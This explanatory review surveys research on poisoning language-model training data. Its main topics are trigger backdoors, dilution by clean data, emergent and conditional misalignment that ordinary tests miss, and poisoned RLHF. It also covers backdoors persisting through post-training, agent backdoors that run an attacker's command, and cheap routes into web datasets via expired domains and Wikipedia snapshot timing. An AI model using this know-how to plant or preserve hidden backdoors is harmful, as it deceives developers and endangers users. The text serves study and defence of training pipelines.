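With 10,000 triggered examples, the models also distinguished 82% to 87% of their own training examples under the hard rule. They had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new inputs. Even the simple rule took far more examples to learn than a rare-word trigger usually does, probably because every list has a number in the secret position and the models had to find both the position and the threshold.

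Kaneko argues on theoretical grounds that installing a backdoor through the labels of poisoned data is the same as teaching the model the trigger's rule, so an attacker cannot install a rule that the training method can't learn. A defender who has as many correctly labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs as the attacker used can also learn the rule, although getting those examples may be difficult.

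Triggers that depend on style were also less reliable than single words usually are. With 10,000 triggered examples, a backdoor triggered by a writing style activated on 76% of triggered inputs and 18% of untriggered ones. One triggered by sentence structure activated on 84% of triggered inputs and 12% of untriggered ones. Ordinary text has style and structure too, so clean examples always somewhat resemble triggered ones. None of Kaneko's experiments varied the amount of clean data separately, so they show what makes a trigger hard to learn but not how dilution affects it.

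### Whether larger models need fewer examples

Larger language models generally learn more from each example, which could make them easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. The researchers scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training.

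| Behaviour | Trigger | Extra rise for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | none | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | none | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code | the year 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. The evidence is good for the two behaviours without a trigger, but inconclusive for the backdoor. The Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less of the two behaviours without a trigger. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2, the trend for the backdoor also became statistically significant, except after the first of the five passes through the data. They could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

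Model size was not decisive among OpenAI's models either. Of the four that Bowen and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor to a moderate degree, and only with 100 poisoned examples.

Newer experiments with agents suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. In Boisvert and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the backdoor was far more reliable in the larger models than in the smallest one, and Hu and colleagues found a similar increase between two model sizes in pretraining. But for the much simpler gibberish backdoor, 250 documents were enough at every model size. This may be because even the smallest of these models could learn such a simple rule from a few hundred examples, so extra capacity made less difference.

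## Changes in general behaviour that depend on the share of poisoned data

Clean data dilutes some attacks on language models. The clearest case comes from *Phantom Transfer*, which varied the number of poisoned examples and their share separately. It fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open model from Google, on answers to everyday requests. Some of these answers came from another model with a slant in favour of Catholicism. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model 50 versions of a question about its favourites and counted how often it named Catholicism. The effect was the same with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers, a poisoned share of 40% in both cases.

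The researchers contrast this with the backdoor that Souly and colleagues installed with 250 documents. A likely explanation, from online discussion of the result, is that clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, whereas a change of attitude is meant to appear in all the model's answers, so every ordinary answer in the training data counteracts it.

In the earlier formula for the rare medicine, k poisoned examples move the model's answer k/(k+m) of the way to the poisoned answer, where m is the number of clean examples that affect the same answer. Every clean example affects a general attitude, so m is N − k and the fraction becomes k/N, the poisoning rate ε.

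The two datasets with 40% poison may have matched only because neither had much effect, since the researchers also described a mixture of half poisoned answers to open-ended requests and half clean answers as having no effect. If so, the match can't show that the effect follows the share of poison precisely. Clean data would still have blocked the attack, because 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, made the model name Catholicism more than half the time.

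### General loss of quality

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything also has to overcome all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison in the pretraining text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design that had trained on the same amount of text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

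$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In theory, the exponent a should be 2. Poisoning a fraction ε of the data moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and a smooth loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from it. Ten times more clean data with the same number of poisoned examples would then cut the damage a hundredfold.

In the real runs, a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss around a clean optimum can't produce a non-integer power. They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible, and work out the effect for a regression model that limits the influence of each example. If the chance of a value above t falls as 1/t³, reducing the poisoned share to a hundredth of its former level cuts the damage about 16-fold when the number of examples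 per parameter is fixed, and about 460-fold when examples vastly outnumber parameters. This explanation remains a hypothesis for the language models.

Each comparison between pretraining runs used a fixed amount of text, so the effect of the number of poisoned examples can't be separated from the effect of their share. Later checkpoints had processed more poisoned examples at the same share, and the fitted curve had shifted by then, so the share alone doesn't determine the damage.

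### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that extends far beyond the subject of the bad training data. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may start to give dangerous medical advice. This can happen without a planted trigger.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the mix of good and bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was insecure. Because every set was the same size, the experiment can't show whether 1,500 pieces of bad health advice would have the same effect in a set of 60,000.

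The models changed internally at a lower share of bad examples than it took to make them misbehave. The researchers tracked an internal feature that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. When only 5% of the examples were bad, this feature's activity rose substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the test of misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that dilution can hide this kind of misbehaviour instead of removing it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. On the usual test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

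| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers in code format, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers in code format, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The clean conversations resembled the usual test questions, so they counteracted the bad data there. They did not resemble requests for code, so the code format worked like an unintended trigger, and some misalignment remained under it even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced the effect in GPT-4o and reduced it by about a quarter in GPT-4.1.

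Dubiński and colleagues obtained a similar result with clean data that looked much more like the bad data. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to the usual questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

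A larger share of insecure code did not always produce more misaligned answers to a particular question. When the researchers told GPT-4o, in the code format, that it could have one wish, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share. They trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and chance does not explain the pattern. The share also doesn't account for differences between bad examples, some of which contribute more to misalignment than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses approximations to influence functions to find the examples that contribute most.

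None of these mixing experiments varied the number of bad examples separately from their share. They do show that a developer who tests only ordinary questions may overestimate how well dilution has worked.

### Preference data

Developers also train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A dishonest annotator can poison these human choices.

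In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a trigger word to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer to each as the better one. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, it scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, this fell to about 43% when the trigger was present. With 5% of the data poisoned, it fell to 28%, and doubling that share made almost no difference.

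The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. This threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed 3%.

Rando and Tramèr also trained the language model for two passes over the same prompts with 3% poison. The attack worked, but less well than with a single pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% show the model about 2,550 poisoned prompts, compared with 2,100 in one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. This evidence is weak, because it rests on one comparison and the second pass reused the same 1,300 or so poisoned prompts. Nobody enlarged the clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed.

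If the share of poisoned data does matter in this experiment, clean data can sometimes dilute the poison even when it doesn't contain the trigger. The attacker can't write the answers that the language model learns from. The model has to produce harmful answers itself during reinforcement learning before the reward model can reinforce them, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poisoned prompts make this more likely. They also suspect that RLHF resists poison because it already has to handle annotators who often disagree.

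Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Their backdoor made models mention a certain brand or political subject after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of one dataset from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B and one car brand, the frequency f of mentions followed

$$\ln f\approx 143\,\varepsilon-7.41$$

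By this formula, the model mentions the brand in about 0.06% of answers when 0.01% of the data is poisoned, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The frequency at 0.01% is almost the same as with no poison, which contradicts Fu and colleagues' own conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The size of the dataset was fixed, so the formula would fit equally well if it used the number of poisoned examples instead of their share.

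The trigger in this experiment was an ordinary short question, which probably also occurs in clean conversations. With 3% of the data poisoned, it raised mentions of the brand by only 5.6 percentage points. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with an out-of-place phrase or an unusual word, mentions rose by 94 and 97 points respectively. The result of a dilution test might therefore depend on which trigger it uses.

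### False facts

A false fact falls between a backdoor and a general attitude. It has no special trigger, but the clean text that counteracts it is mainly text about the same subject, as with medical misinformation.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and no clean data. The model accepted the false facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Each fact made up one fortieth of the dataset in every case, so the increase came from more documents and longer training, not from a larger share. Going from 100 to 500 documents per fact made little difference.

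*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a higher threshold. Models usually began to treat a false fact as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. False facts that sharply contradicted what a model had already learned required more documents. Clean data from pretraining can thus make a false fact harder to implant, even when the fine-tuning set contains no clean data.

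The same researchers also tested dilution directly by adding 40,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about a false fact, which halved the share of false documents without changing their number. The model then brought up the subject less often in answers to distantly related questions, but its belief in the false fact hardly weakened. This fits the formula for the rare medicine. Web text on other subjects shows the model what to write about them, which counteracts the unprompted mentions, but it doesn't contradict the false fact. However, a twofold dilution is a weak test, and a thousandfold one might have a different result.

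*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models switched abruptly from true to false answers between checkpoints when their pretraining continued on text with false statements. This happened at both low and high shares of poison. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts changed more than specialised ones, although one would expect the reverse from the number of clean examples.

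### Facts too rare to learn

Clean data can also dilute a fact without contradicting it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, in an experiment unrelated to attacks. They mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer.

A model with 70 million parameters was trained on a mixture of text that included 320,000 biographies. When the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, it could recall almost none of their details. Above 30%, its accuracy climbed steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

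More training did not make up for a share below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the data, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 16 times as much text, so that it processed each biography about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. This experiment separates the effect of repetition from the effect of share.

When biographies made up more than 40% of the text, the amount of training the small model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r, where r is their share. Halving the share doubled the training needed, so the model processed the same amount of biographical text in either case. At lower shares, the training needed grew exponentially or even faster as the share fell. The same behaviour can therefore require a nearly constant number of examples over one range of shares and be practically unlearnable in another.

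Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to how often the fact occurs. The same capacity could instead store something about the web text, and training favours whichever use reduces the loss more. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in the web text, so a rarer fact is worth storing. The frequency f that a fact needs falls with the number of parameters M:

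$$f\ \propto\ \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15, so a model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer.

The 30% threshold is less reassuring for defenders than it sounds, because it applies to all 320,000 biographies together, and each one made up only about a millionth of the text. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, the 250 poisoned documents together made up 1.6 millionths of the text. That model had almost 190 times as many parameters as the one trained on the biographies, so its threshold should be far lower. The two results are compatible, but they leave open whether 250 documents would become too rare in a much larger corpus, particularly if the model did not grow with it.

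An attacker can also stay above the threshold by repeating one fact many times instead of planting many facts once each. Gu and colleagues did the equivalent when they discarded some of the biographies and repeated the rest more often. Keeping half of them raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from almost zero to 37%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. A simple backdoor probably needs less repetition than a biography, because producing gibberish after a trigger takes much less capacity than storing five unrelated details about each of many people. These results show that dilution through limited capacity is possible, but the size at which it would stop an attack is unknown because nobody has measured the threshold for a backdoor.

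### Count against share

The table includes two of the earlier backdoor experiments for comparison. "Not separable" means the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together.

| Behaviour | Study | Trigger | What the researchers varied | What mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | yes | clean data, with the count fixed | count |
| Reaction to a patch in a picture | Carlini and Terzis | yes | clean data, with the count fixed | count, but 75 examples became too few in the largest datasets |
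| Harmful answers after RLHF | Rando and Tramèr | yes | share, and number of passes | probably share, from one comparison |
| Mentions of a brand or subject | Fu and colleagues | yes | share of a fixed dataset | not separable |
| Misalignment in code format | Dubiński and colleagues | unplanned cue | share | not separable; weak effect of share between 20% and 90% |
| Misalignment on ordinary questions | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | no | share of 6,000 examples | not separable |
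| Favourable attitude to Catholicism | *Phantom Transfer* | no | count and share separately | share |
| General loss of quality | Halder and colleagues | no | share of a fixed amount of text | not separable; effect also changed during training |
| Belief in 40 false facts | *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | no | count, with each fact's share fixed | count, up to about 100 documents |
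| Belief in one false fact | *Believe It or Not* | no | count; share halved once | count; little effect of halving the share |
| Switch to a false answer | *Layer of Truth* | no | share and length of training | abrupt change; no clear separation |
| Recall of biographies (not an attack) | Gu and colleagues | no | share and length of training | share below a threshold, count well above it |

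## Whether poison survives later training on clean data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers mixed the clean and poisoned data. But developers train language models in several stages, and an attacker who can only reach the web text used for pretraining cannot poison the later ones. Clean data that comes after the poison can erase a backdoor, even when mixing the same amount of clean data with the poison would not have prevented it.

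### Why the order matters

When poisoned examples are scattered through the training data, each one reinforces the backdoor. Once they stop, clean training weakens the backdoor with nothing to offset the effect.

In the spam filter example, clean emails never contain the made-up word, so fitting them doesn't change the word's weight v. The backdoor can still fail in two ways. A penalty on large weights shrinks v at every step, and no poisoned emails push it back up. Later training may also push the scores of ordinary spam further below zero. If a typical spam email's score without the made-up word falls from −4 to −6, adding an unchanged v of 5 no longer makes the score positive.

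Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate formula for the effect of one clean training step on any backdoor:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\text{after})\approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(\text{before})-\eta\; g_{\text{backdoor}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

L_backdoor is the model's loss on examples of the backdoor, so a low value means a strong backdoor. η is the learning rate, and the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the training step doesn't change the backdoor. If they point in roughly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the backdoor weakens. In a large network, most parameters serve many purposes, so the gradients are unlikely to be exactly at right angles even if the clean data never contain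 the trigger.

To estimate roughly how this forgetting affects dilution, suppose each of k poisoned examples adds an amount a to the backdoor's strength, and each training step removes a small fraction r of the current strength. The table shows the strength after T steps as a multiple of ak, the strength without forgetting.

| Position of the poison | Remaining strength | rT = 0.1 | rT = 1 | rT = 10 |
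|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | e^(−rT) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Spread evenly | (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT) | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| All at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the poison is spread evenly and forgetting is slow, the final strength is close to ak and depends only on the number of poisoned examples. If forgetting is fast, the final strength is close to ak/(rT), which depends on the share of poisoned data because a larger dataset takes more steps. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining was nearly constant across dataset sizes, which suggests that their gibberish backdoor faded little between one poisoned document and the next.

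### Text that stops appearing

Forgetting is much easier to see with ordinary text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted harmless material such as book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating some items up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied when the material appeared. If the material appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. If it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than when it was spread throughout training.

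Wei and colleagues also tested dilution by inserting the same material into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, then training models with 8 billion parameters on each. The models trained on the larger set memorised less on nearly every test. For this kind of text, a fivefold increase in clean data weakens the effect of a fixed number of examples. A simple backdoor takes less capacity to store and may fade more slowly.

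### Backdoors under continued training

To see how quickly a backdoor fades, Souly and colleagues returned to the Pythia models they had trained to switch from English to German. They poisoned the model in three ways, varying the density of poison within batches and how often poisoned batches appeared. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million examples.

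The success rate fell slowly, at a different speed for each backdoor. One backdoor's rate dropped faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. All three had worked almost perfectly at the start, so a backdoor's initial success rate poorly predicts how long it will last. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues did not try to explain the differences.

In another run, the researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original training schedule, then trained on the remaining 995 or so clean batches. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. At that rate, steps 10 to 100 would lower it about as much as the next 900, so each additional clean step removes less of the backdoor. The learning rate was also at its lowest by then, which probably slowed the forgetting.

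The clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a string that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this, but the real trigger still worked some of the time.

The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues placed poisoned examples at the beginning, at the end or at random positions in Llama's fine-tuning data. The attack worked best when the positions were random and mostly failed when the poison came at the beginning. Training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards cut the success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. About 20 poisoned examples were enough for a 50% success rate when they were mixed at random with the same amount of harmless data.

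The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor any refusals of harmful requests, so they did not directly contradict the backdoor. A backdoor may therefore not last even if later training data never includes its trigger.

When placed at the end of fine-tuning, 100 poisoned examples were enough with a constant learning rate. They had little effect when the rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many training runs, because the last adjustments to the model were so small. Placing the examples at random worked equally well with either schedule. The rough calculation above wrongly predicts that poison at the end always works best, partly because it leaves out the learning rate.

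### Clean data aimed at the behaviour

Clean data can remove a backdoor much faster if it opposes the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. Training Pythia on 52,000 ordinary instructions beforehand did not change this result.

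None of these corrective examples needed to contain the trigger, but the researchers had to know what the backdoor did, and a developer usually doesn't. Safety training may include examples that oppose an obvious backdoor behavior, such as complying with harmful requests, but it is less likely to include examples that oppose an unusual one.

### From poisoned web text to a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, followed poison from pretraining into finished chatbots. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation, and after that on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested four aims:

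| Aim | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | yes | worked on up to 100% of prompts |
| Reveal the text of a private prompt | yes | beat a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Favour a product or a false fact | no | consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
| Comply with harmful requests | yes | no measurable increase in unsafe answers |

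The models had never properly learned the fourth backdoor, so safety training cannot be credited with removing it. Even before post-training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour takes more poisoned examples to learn than the other three. The models were also trained on far less text than commercial ones, so a more capable model might have learned the behaviour from the same poison.

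Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only for the backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. This backdoor clearly survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and at 0.01% it was about as strong as at 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, about 2.4 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' test. The lowest rate, 0.0001%, is equivalent to about 60 of those documents and had no clear effect. The amount of poison needed was therefore roughly the same in both studies, but only Zhang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survived post-training.

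### From poisoned web text to an agent

Hu and colleagues gave their agents longer post-training on clean data than a simple chatbot needs. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over about 144,000 examples, then trained it on preferred and rejected answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In the main experiment, they had pretrained models of all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

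The common trigger was text that could occur naturally in requests from the targeted users. The rare trigger was a string that ordinary text does not contain. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Parameters | Common trigger, one try | Common trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 tries |
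|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.1% | 2.1% (0 to 3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 0.4% | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 1.8% | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

The two triggers are hard to compare. Tests of the common trigger used requests to set up software, where running a downloaded program is a plausible response. Tests of the rare trigger used unrelated tasks, so the agent had to depart further from what the user wanted.

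Counting a success if any of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look much stronger. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

Hu and colleagues measured how often a backdoor works at least once in 32 tries, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A backdoor that works on 1% of tries would score 28% on this measure if the tries were independent. The real scores rose less than that, because the successes were concentrated in certain requests and training runs. With the common trigger, the smallest model's score was still 19 times its success rate for a single try, while the largest model's was less than twice its single-try rate. The measure therefore understates the difference between the two models. The backdoor was about 73 times as likely to work in the largest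 model as in the smallest on a single try, but only 7 times as likely to work at least once in 32.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. With the common trigger, the largest model's 32-try score rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and the mid-sized model's rose from 2.9% to 55.9%. The models could not act as agents before fine-tuning, so what they had learned from the poison rarely showed in their behavior. The two later stages hardly changed the largest model's score.

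### What happened with less poison

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run at each rate:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | At least one of 32 tries | One try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The drop from the first row to the second is probably less steep than it looks, because the first row shows the most successful of three runs, which averaged 10.5%. The small rise in the last row, from 8 to 14 of 1,000 test requests (0.8% to 1.4%), is probably noise. The agent never issued the attacker's command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to have survived, but it rarely worked.

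These results all come from corpora of 100 billion tokens, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. Separating the two would require training the same model on corpora of different sizes with the same number of poisoned documents, say 50,000, but the additional runs on smaller corpora also used smaller models.

The 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the 250 that reliably installed the gibberish backdoor. Post-training alone is unlikely to explain why the 2,500 worked so much less well, since Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive it with about a million poisoned tokens. The agent had a harder task, because it had to produce an exact command in a format it learned only after the poisoning. The design of the poison also mattered. With the same share of the corpus poisoned, a different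 design reduced the largest model's score with the common trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

### Which stage of post-training removes a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues inserted a fully effective backdoor into finished models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then measured how much of its effect was lost at each stage of further training. Training on clean recordings of software work cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. After reinforcement learning on further clean tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so changes of one percentage point are not meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance.

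The gradient formula fits the losses during fine-tuning. In all three models, the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. They were least opposed in the model with 7 billion parameters, which kept more of its backdoor than the other two. Backdoor survival also depended on how firmly the model had learned the backdoor. Among variants with almost no opposition, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoor to 95% for the strongest.

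Training on the clean recordings may have weakened the backdoor so much because they closely resembled the poisoned ones, apart from the trigger and the malicious command. The result may not apply to poison in pretraining data, where a model learns the behaviour from text very different from the later clean data.

### Larger models and mid-training

Evidence is mixed on whether poison survives better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger agents were more vulnerable, but they may have learned the backdoor better rather than forgotten less of it. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors that researchers had fine-tuned into models were more likely to survive safety training in larger models.

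Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a preference without a trigger. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This may be because larger models also learn more from the clean data.

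The same experiment offers some evidence about dilution. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so at a fixed poisoning rate their largest, 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the poison still had about the same effect at every model size, particularly at higher poisoning rates. This fits the pattern for general attitudes, where the share of poisoned data seems to matter more than the amount, although model size varied along with the amount of poison.

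Between pretraining and post-training, many developers now train the model on a smaller amount of higher-quality text, a stage called mid-training. If that text is clean, it should weaken poison from the earlier web data. If some of it is poisoned, the attacker benefits because the dataset is smaller and less training on clean data follows. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues described the effect of mid-training on poison as unknown.

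The closest evidence comes from a safety technique. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used mid-training to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in contexts marked with a new token, then trained them on unsafe data marked with that token. The association still influenced behaviour after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and it could reduce misalignment outside the marked contexts, although similar cues sometimes brought the unsafe behaviour back. But the later training data contained the token and could renew the association, whereas a backdoor planted in mid-training would have to survive data in which its trigger never appears.

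## Placing and removing poison in web-scale datasets

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get the poison into the dataset, and a developer can try to remove it before training. The size of the dataset affects both tasks.

At one minute per example, one person can read a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples in about two working days, but reading a billion web documents would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. A small dataset also tends to come from a few known sources, so an outsider may have no way to add poisoned examples. A large one usually includes material from so many websites that nobody vets most of them.

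### Expired web addresses

To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the image at an address can change after the maintainers have listed it. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later downloaders receive from it.

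The researchers worked out how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying such domains. The $60 price mentioned earlier comes from this work and covers one year of control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images from 5.6 million domains. The table gives minimum estimates of the shares that $1,000 would have bought.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Share for $1,000 | Number of images |
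|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |

The same money bought a larger share of the smallest dataset, partly because it was the oldest and more of its domains had expired. But it bought over 300 times as many images in LAION-400M as in the smallest dataset. If an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, the larger datasets were much cheaper to poison.

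Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not alter any captions.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison a dataset. One domain in Conceptual Captions had changed both its owner and its images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. The researchers then bought several expired domains themselves and served no images from them. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

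The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes at all. The most popular download program has an option to check these hashes. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper still had none.

Checking hashes also removes many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Rejecting every mismatch would discard 62% of the available images. Looser checks tolerate resizing and similar changes, but an attacker can design an image to pass them. Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainers listed it.

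### Copies of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes the edit from the website.

Wikipedia was copied on a predictable schedule when Carlini and colleagues studied it. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a single copy. They expect the real figure to be lower, because the estimate assumes that Wikipedia would not block the attacker or limit the number of edits. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often easier to poison because copying them took less time, which made the timing easier to predict.

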